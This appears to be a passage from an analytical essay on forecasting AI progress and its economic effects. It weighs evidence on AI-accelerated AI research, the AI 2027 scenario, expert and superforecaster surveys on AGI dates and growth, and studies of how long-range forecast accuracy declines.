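They conclude that the evidence, which they call preliminary and sometimes mixed, is consistent with an intelligence explosion. That seems fair, but it is a much better reason to prepare for an explosion than to predict a particular date for one.

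### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up AI research without causing an explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score.

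Their calculation follows a small improvement around the feedback loop. They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, this adds about 1% to research effort. They also estimate that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, so the resulting improvement is as large as the first. If each point raised productivity by more than 15%, each round of improvement would be larger than the last and progress would accelerate by itself.

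To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no benefit at the start. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the feedback seems too weak to sustain an acceleration.

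Feedback below the threshold can still make progress much faster. At 9% a point, each round of improvement is a little under 0.6 times as large as the last, and the rounds add up to more than twice the original improvement. If the numbers of researchers and chips kept growing at their usual rate, the pace of progress would more than double and then hold steady. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic could therefore happen without self-sustaining acceleration.

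The 15% threshold is uncertain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times. That would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of the current figure. But companies have recently and rapidly increased the computing power they devote to AI research assistants, and counting that as extra effort would reduce the return and raise the threshold.

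Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Any such acceleration might still be temporary. For example, if the code that runs a model uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. Progress would then depend on other parts of the system, where AI might help less.

### What the laboratories measure

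AI companies publish several figures on how much of their own work AI does. Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. collect the main ones.

| Company | What it measures | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI writes | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August 2026 |
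| Anthropic | Code that each engineer adds per day | About eight times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing power that internal coding assistants use | 100 times as much in July 2026 as six months earlier |

None of these figures measures how much research has sped up. An engineer who produces eight times as much code doesn't make eight times as many discoveries. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase in code implies researchers are more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. OpenAI's figure measures how much computing power the company uses for AI assistance, which could rise 100-fold from a tiny base without much effect on results.

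Surveys of staff are even harder to interpret. In October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, Infobae reports. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speedup doesn't translate directly into the company's. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

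Anthropic's 26% is the closest to a direct measure of automation, but five months of data are too few to predict a precise date. If the share keeps rising by five percentage points a month, it reaches 100% in November 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve instead, with the odds doubling every month as they did between March and August, it reaches 99% by April 2027. Both calculations assume that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the trend suggests. Even with full automation on this measure, people would still supervise and perhaps choose what to work on.

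Data from other companies suggest slower progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, so Anthropic may be moving faster, or the companies may be measuring different things.

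### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is the most detailed attempt to turn these trends into dates. It estimates when AI would outperform the best human programmers at AI companies, partly by extending the trend in METR's horizon and allowing for the possibility that each doubling takes less time than the last. In the scenario, AI reaches that point in March 2027.

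If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a time horizon of 16 hours grows to a working year in 21 months, compared with 28 months if the doubling time stays constant. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so this extrapolation also has a finite-time singularity.

The forecasters estimated how long people alone would take to reach each further advance after AI overtakes programmers, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work. If AI made research five times as fast, for example, five years of human progress would take one year. Nobody can observe either number in advance. The forecasters said their uncertainty increased substantially beyond 2026, because until then they were mostly extending existing trends in computing power and test scores. From 2027, the forecast depends on how much AI accelerates its own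 development.

The same group's later AI Futures Model simulates this feedback as one process. More computing power and better software lengthen the task horizon until AI can do all of a company's coding. Progress then depends increasingly on how well AI chooses which experiments to run. The simulation makes it easier to see how one assumption affects the others, but someone still has to judge what horizon would let AI replace every programmer.

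Recent evidence about these forecasts conflicts. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that METR's findings put Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam finds that the length of tasks AI completes inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicted.

Other forecasters who follow these trends expect AI to automate research within a few years. *METR Time Horizons* gave a median forecast of three years from early 2026 for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), even with progress forecast to slow. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gave at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He was describing what such a system could plausibly do,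 so his estimate can't be used to date a change in economic growth.

### From automated research to the economy

Even if AI automated AI research in 2028, ordinary economic forecasts might keep working for years. For the US economy, at about $31 trillion, to grow 10% in one year instead of 2%, it would have to produce an extra $2.5 trillion of goods and services that year. Better AI software would have to be used across a large part of the economy to add that much.

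Companies have been slow to benefit from AI. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three, or less than 0.3 percentage points a year. Executives may be poor judges of technology that doesn't exist yet, but their expectations affect how soon they adopt it.

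AI could also become much better at improving AI without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Companies can train AI quickly on software and mathematics because a computer can check the results. Progress might stay slow in work where success is harder to judge, so AI research could accelerate while output hardly changed. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

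METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to see and use a computer screen than for software tasks. If both horizons double at the same rate, computer use is 16 to 19 months behind software with a doubling time of 89 days, and three to four years behind with a doubling time of seven months.

Physical work is further behind. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Reaching an eight-hour working day would take about eight more doublings, or about two years at the fastest rate and more than four and a half at the slowest. Companies would then need to build the robots. METR has found similar exponential growth in several kinds of work, but this doesn't show that physical skills will improve as fast as programming.

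Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would have to find specialised materials, and companies would have to comply with regulations. Governments and local opposition could also slow AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that opponents forced the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Governments or companies could also pause development.

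These delays might be shorter than they were for earlier technologies, because a company that already uses AI can switch to a better model almost immediately, whereas a factory that switched to electricity had to replace its machinery. Progress on narrow tasks could also spread to other work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system built to improve test scores might discover how to learn new tasks from very few examples, which would make it useful in many more jobs. Such a system could also help companies reorganise their work around it.

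Extrapolations of METR's trend differ by about two years on when the time horizon will reach a working month. The time from then until ordinary economic models fail could vary by much more, and METR's trend provides almost no information about it.

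## What experts and forecasting platforms expect

Most recent estimates give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by a date between the early 2030s and the late 2050s. None of the groups surveyed about economic growth expects it to come close to 30% a year, even if AI advances very quickly.

### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected responses to its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers emailed nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses. They asked in which year the chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, would reach 50%. The combined answer was 2042, compared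 with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

When respondents were asked instead about automating every occupation, their answer was 2098. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so the two dates should be almost the same.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey that asked when occupations would become automatable, whether or not anyone automated them. The answer was 2116, compared with 2047 for tasks, so slow adoption doesn't explain the gap. The organisers of the latest survey don't know why the answers differ so much. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the date by 56 years, while eight years of AI progress changed the answer about tasks by only 19 years.

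Only about 10% of the researchers replied, and those at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their answers from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

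- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert put the chance at 80%. Assuming it happened, the median expert gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80%, with a median date of 2047.

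The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100. With that chance included, the experts' median answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057.

The experts also seem to expect current trends to slow. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030, and the superforecasters' median was 2028. When the survey began, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks. Even if that length doubled only every seven months, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

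Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, gives a much earlier date. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its median forecast for the first "general AI system" was 2062 in 2020 and had moved to 2032 in April 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the Metaculus definition requires some robotic skill but doesn't test whether AI can carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters gave only a 25% chance that a system meeting the same definition would exist by 2048.

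| Who answered | When | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation automatable | 2098 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
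| Metaculus forecasters | April 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |

Differences in how demanding the definitions are can't fully explain these dates. The date for high-level machine intelligence is eight years earlier than the date for the institute's AGI, even though it should be later because only high-level machine intelligence includes physical work. The surveys had different respondents, and the institute also required a commercial product and its panel's agreement.

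Forecasts of what a panel will agree on can be checked later, but they are easy to misreport. A respondent who is certain that 30% of panelists will call AI progress "rapid" is certain that most will say it wasn't. It would be wrong to report her answer as a 30% chance of rapid progress. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after making an error about a question of this kind.

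### Why most economists expect a one-time gain

Economists have mostly published estimates of how much AI will add to productivity over the next decade or so. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises estimates by Daron Acemoglu, by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, by the OECD, and by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which analyses US economic policy.

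| Estimate | What AI raises | Extra growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Total factor productivity | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | GDP, up to 2035 | about 0.15 |
| OECD (2025) | Labour productivity in countries highly exposed to AI | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | Total factor productivity | 0.5 to 1.3 |

Total factor productivity is the residual in CBO's equation. Even under the highest of these estimates, growth would rise only from about 2% to a little over 3%.

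These estimates are low partly because economists usually start with a fixed list of tasks that AI can do. If AI reduces costs by 15% in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity rises by about 0.75%. If companies take ten years to adopt the technology, annual growth is about 0.075 percentage points higher during that decade. Growth then returns to its old rate, although the economy stays slightly richer.

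If AI took over another 5% of the economy's work every year, with the same savings, it would add 0.75 percentage points to growth each year until it ran out of tasks. O'Neill and colleagues note that the low estimates consider only recent models, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. These estimates are therefore useful for judging what existing AI might do, but they can't rule out faster growth from AI that does research.

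Anton Korinek, who models an economy after AGI, finds that productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. Published estimates differ by a factor of more than 200, largely because they describe different kinds of AI.

### Growth if AI advances rapidly

Karger and colleagues tried to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. They forecast average US growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, first taking everything into account, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030.

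In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI has to do all this as cheaply and reliably as people do, although companies and governments might still delay using it. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

The table shows each group's median growth forecasts.

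| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2045–2049, overall | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even the economists' overall forecasts are higher than most official ones. The two official long-run forecasts in the comparison are for growth of 1.3% and 1.6% in the late 2040s, about one percentage point below the economists' forecasts. A gap of that size would matter a lot for government debt, but it wouldn't make the official models unusable.

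Economists who explained why they expected growth to stay modest most often mentioned slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to affect productivity measurably. The economists also cited ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that in the rapid scenario, social unrest or people leaving the workforce might reduce growth.

Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in 2045–2049 would be above 7%, and the median AI expert gave the same chance to growth above 9.3%. Some AI experts expected growth well above 10%. But Karger and colleagues capped forecasts at 10% when they combined them, to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the results. The combined distributions therefore can't show how much probability respondents gave to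 explosive growth.

The survey may also have encouraged cautious answers. Its website prominently displayed historical growth, and Karger and colleagues suggest respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to those figures. The sample may have missed the people who expect the fastest AI progress. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave the rapid scenario a higher chance than these respondents did, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

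### Whether AI researchers expect an explosion

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. They then asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?"

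Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that progress would become explosive. Eleven mentioned limited computing power, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell which were good.

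Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Exceptions included a professor who saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work and a company researcher who expected gradual change.

Agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it might seem, partly because the two groups work in very different conditions. Company researchers said their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI, and one recalled seeing earlier objections turn out to be wrong. An academic said that raising the subject could make a researcher look like a crackpot. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join AI companies, which benefit when investors believe in it too.

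Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of their participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so their counts can't show what AI researchers in general think. They also asked about AI progress, not economic growth. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on deployment, half expected companies to reserve AI that could do research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Kokotajlo described the same situation, in which research speeds up before output does.

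### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham compared growth forecasts and concluded that people disagreed mainly about how quickly AI would improve. O'Neill and colleagues explain the disagreement similarly, saying that AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't.

Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they broke down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen.

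Cunningham's explanation could still hold for the wider debate. Disagreement about the speed of AI progress matters little in this survey because most of the economists think AI has a limited effect on growth. Their median growth forecasts were 2.0% with slow AI progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. If one economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another gives it 50%, with slow progress as the only alternative, their average forecasts differ by about half a percentage point. If both instead expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, their forecasts would differ by about 11 points.

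Respondents may also have interpreted the same scenario differently. Those who departed from it usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics than it described. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI, though Karger and colleagues think this effect is small.

Experts may also expect AI to change society more than it changes GDP. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, which is close to the definition of transformative AI. Median growth forecasts don't always reflect expectations like this. Someone who gave a 35% chance to 10% growth and a 65% chance to 2.5% growth would have a median forecast of 2.5%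 but a mean forecast of 5.1%.

### How AGI could arrive with growth below 5%

An economist can consistently forecast both AGI by 2035, as the institute defines it, and only a small, temporary rise in growth. Suppose she accepts Jones's calculation that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19%. If companies take ten years from 2035 to make the change and ordinary growth is 2%, the economy would grow by about 3.8% a year until 2045 and by 2% a year after that.

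Growth stays below 5% in this example mainly because the elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and everything else is low, which leaves physical work and machinery as a bottleneck. Slow adoption matters less, since growth would be only about 4.6% even if the change took just seven years.

With an elasticity of one half, as in the earlier hypothetical economy, automating half of the tasks could double output. Growth would then be 9.3% a year if the transition took ten years, and would stay below 5% only if it took at least about 24 years. If AGI also designed robots that could do the physical work, the bottleneck could disappear.

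A further delay is possible because AI could meet the institute's definition of AGI while costing five times as much as the workers it outperformed. Most companies would have little reason to replace those workers until the price fell.

The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario is harder to defend in this way, because that scenario already includes robots that do most physical tasks better than people, at no greater cost. To expect such slow growth in the late 2040s, the economists have to assume that adoption will still be limited more than fifteen years later, or that something else, such as energy or the few tasks machines still can't do, will hold back output.

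## How fast forecasts lose accuracy with distance

Experts who forecast growth for the late 2040s are looking about twenty years ahead. Their forecasts are worth using only if they still beat a simple baseline that far out. To measure how far ahead forecasts can do this, researchers have to score old forecasts against what happened. They have plenty of forecasts that looked less than a year ahead, but very few that looked more than ten years ahead.

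### Up to a few years ahead

Much of the evidence on shorter periods comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which ordinary volunteers and superforecasters put probabilities on world events. Luke Muehlhauser describes some of its results in a review of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy. The measure of accuracy is roughly how often forecasters put more than 50% on the right answer. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days.

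On these questions, ordinary forecasters couldn't beat even guessing more than about a year ahead. The superforecasters still beat it at the longest range the tournament could measure. Muehlhauser thinks the results are compatible with a fairly slow decline in the superforecasters' accuracy over longer periods. But most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, so extending the pattern to ten years is mostly guesswork.

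The way tournaments word their questions also makes the decline hard to interpret. Suppose a question asks whether a bank will fail by the end of the year, and it has a 10% chance of failing each month. At the start of January, the correct forecast is 72%. At the start of December, if the bank is still open, it is 10%. A forecaster who gives the correct forecast each time will look much more accurate in December, even though her foresight hasn't improved.

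Two public websites have somewhat longer records. The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On PredictionBook, where hobbyists record predictions about anything they like, forecasts of less than a year scored 0.162 on average and forecasts of more than five years scored 0.140. The longer forecasts were more accurate, probably because people asked easier questions about the more distant future. On Metaculus, where moderators check the questions, longer forecasts scored slightly worse, at about 0.17 compared with 0.15 for those of less than a year.

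On both sites, events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap was larger over longer periods. People may find it easy to imagine a striking event within five years and forget how rarely such events happen.

### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that secession, war or negotiation would change a border in each of 40 cases. Some forecasters specialised in the subject, and the rest were well-educated people from other fields.

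The table shows average Brier scores, so lower numbers are better. The baseline gives every case the same probability, which is the share of cases that changed in that period. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the baseline is harder to beat than one available at the time.

| Question | Years ahead | Baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
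| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons were still far more accurate than the baseline after 25 years. On average, they had given a 72% chance to the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the others. Non-specialists had given 52% and 13%.

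Specialists in borders and secession did no better than non-specialists. Both groups' scores (lower is better) were about a third below the baseline at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth below it at 25. Tetlock and colleagues extend the curve and find that, just after 50 years, border forecasts would do no better than answering 50% to every question. A base rate is harder to beat than a constant 50%, so by this measure the forecast horizon for borders probably isn't much longer than 25 years.

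The evidence that anyone can forecast anything over 25 years is encouraging but thin. The nuclear results depend on three countries: India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose questions about things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and they describe their method as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

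Forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk builds up over time. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 41% chance of happening within 25. But most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave lower figures for later periods than a constant risk would imply. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years. That supports using survey averages for distant dates in AI forecasts, although an average can't remove a mistake that most respondents share.

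### Why older predictions teach so little

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser looked for evidence about forecast accuracy in predictions published in the 1960s and 1970s, and concluded that most of them were nearly useless for this purpose. Many are too vague to score. For example, someone predicted in 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be. Other predictions are precise but hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the sources Muehlhauser found gave no figure for exactly that year.

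Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, and they had little incentive to be accurate when nobody planned to check. When one group did better than another, the studies usually couldn't show why. Muehlhauser was unsure how much the results would apply to his own organisation's forecasts, which are often about events with no clear precedent.

The lack of a baseline is probably the most serious problem. A 1980 forecast had world population rising from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, which was only 2% above the actual figure of about 6.2 billion. Simply extending the 1.9% growth rate of the 1970s would have given about 6.6 billion, only 6% too high, so most of the forecast's accuracy came from choosing a quantity that changes slowly.

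*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate the predictions, and about 45% counted as accurate. The best included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

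Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, tried to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their predictions. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. They gave odds implying chances of 17% to 83% for a separate list of less likely innovations, so they presumably gave each item on the main list more than 83%. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident. If they gave every prediction a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every prediction a 50% chance.

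This result is still shaky, because some of the predictions were ambiguous enough that the judges disagreed about them, and Kahn and Wiener said elsewhere in the book that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. There is also no baseline from other experts in 1967. If those experts would have expected only 20 of the 100 innovations, then Kahn and Wiener did well to get 45 right, though they chose their probabilities badly.

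### How the error in a trend grows

Kahn and Wiener thought that broad trends were easier to project than particular events, and trends do have a better record. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the simplest method, which is to assume that the cost of a technology will keep falling at its past average rate. They worked with the logarithm of cost, so a steady percentage fall is a straight line. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount plus a random shock. If K is the typical size of a shock, then:

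expected squared error = K² × (t + t²/m)

Here t is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend.

The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. Independent shocks partly cancel out, so their squared sizes add up, and t years of them contribute t × K². The second term comes from misjudging the trend. The average of m past changes has an expected squared error of K²/m. The forecaster applies the same wrong slope every year, so after t years the error is t times as large and its expected square is t² × K²/m.

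The table shows the typical error (the square root of the formula) as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 23.5 | 13.2 |

Fifteen more years of data barely improve a forecast for next year, because next year's shock causes most of the error, but they reduce the typical error of a forecast twenty years ahead by more than a third. Shocks and uncertainty about the trend contribute equally to the error when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the trend contributes more.

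For example, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 10% a year, and their K is about 0.15. On that trend, the price in 20 years will be about 14% of today's. With 20 years of data, the formula gives a roughly two-thirds chance that the price ends up between 5% and 35% of today's. With five years of data, the range widens to between 3% and 61%. Both forecasts are imprecise, but a large fall is likely in either case.

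To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 technologies from past dates, using only the data available at the time. They made about 6,400 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes in cost and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts. But squared errors were about twice as large as expected, probably because an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. The typical errors in the table are therefore about 30% too small.

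Forecasts based on more years of data were more accurate, up to 16 years, the longest period tested in detail. The trends in these technologies were therefore fairly stable, although the data included some clear structural breaks. If trends had changed often, older data would have been misleading and a shorter record might have worked better.

The test was also somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to leave out. Even among the technologies that remained, progress over the longest distances was slightly slower than forecast.

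Some forecasters predict a product's cost from how much of it has been made instead of from time, on the theory that companies get better at making a product as they make more of it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) examines this method and assumes, as is common, that the forecaster already knows future production. In practice, forecasters would have to predict production too, and their errors would add to the errors about cost. Forecasts of AI capability based on computing power have the same problem, because they depend on a forecast of computing power.

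### Forecasts of growth over decades

The same formula helps explain how a growth forecast can be poor for next year but good for the average over thirty years. Suppose an economy's growth varies randomly around a fixed average, with a typical deviation of two percentage points a year, and economists have 60 years of data. Their typical error is about two percentage points for next year's growth, about 0.7 points for average growth over ten years, and less than half a point over thirty years, because good and bad years cancel out. But the error in the forecast size of the economy still grows, to about 13% after thirty years.

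CBO's slow and fast cases for 2021 to 2051 had growth 0.5 percentage points below and 0.4 points above its central forecast. In this example, growth would fall outside that range nearly a third of the time. Errors of that size have a large effect on projected federal debt.

The example is probably too optimistic, because average growth can drift. Productivity growth in the United States was much slower after 2000 than in the 1950s, and economists can't tell quickly whether a slow decade is bad luck or a lasting change. CBO's two-thirds range for nominal growth over twelve years is wider than the example's, at 1.2 percentage points either side of the middle compared with about 0.6, though CBO's range also covers inflation.

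None of this gives economists much advantage over a baseline. If growth varies around a fixed average, the best forecast for a distant year is that average, which anyone can look up. Tetlock and colleagues note that experts in Tetlock's larger study of shorter-range forecasts had trouble beating simple base rates on macroeconomic indicators. The forecast horizon for growth may therefore be only a few years, even though forecasts over thirty years have been close enough to plan with. People may mistake accuracy that comes from a stable economy for forecasting skill.

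Forecasts of accelerating growth have a worse record. Von Foerster's population formula and Roodman's curve for world output each fitted thousands of years of history, but growth later fell well below what they implied. There are too few such forecasts to say how often they fail, and neither model included AI.

### How forecasts of AI have done

Few AI forecasts have reached the dates they were made for, and those that have mostly underestimated progress. The clearest test is of METR's original estimate that the task horizon doubles about every seven months. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about three hours, so at that rate the best horizon would have reached six or seven hours by April 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and the low end of its interval was 8.5 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks in the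 meantime, but progress seems to have outpaced the original trend within a year.

A forecaster could use only the data since 2024, when progress sped up, but the formula gives a larger error for shorter records. The typical error five years ahead is 2.9 times K with about seven years of data and 4.2 times K with two. The shorter record is still better if the trend really changed in 2024, but worse if the recent speed was partly luck. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster had larger random shocks, so AI trends may be less steady than most of those in their data.

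Forecasts of when AI will match people can't be scored yet, but they have moved earlier. Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, AI researchers moved their date for machines that do every task better than people 17 years closer, and Metaculus forecasters brought theirs forward by 30 years between 2020 and 2026. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, their next revision should be as likely to make the date later as earlier. Several large revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters had been reacting too slowly. But these revisions may all be reactions to one surprise, the success of large language models, which would make them closer to one error than to several.

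It is too early to judge the accuracy of more aggressive forecasts. The early evidence on *AI 2027* conflicts, and its boldest predictions are for 2027 and later.

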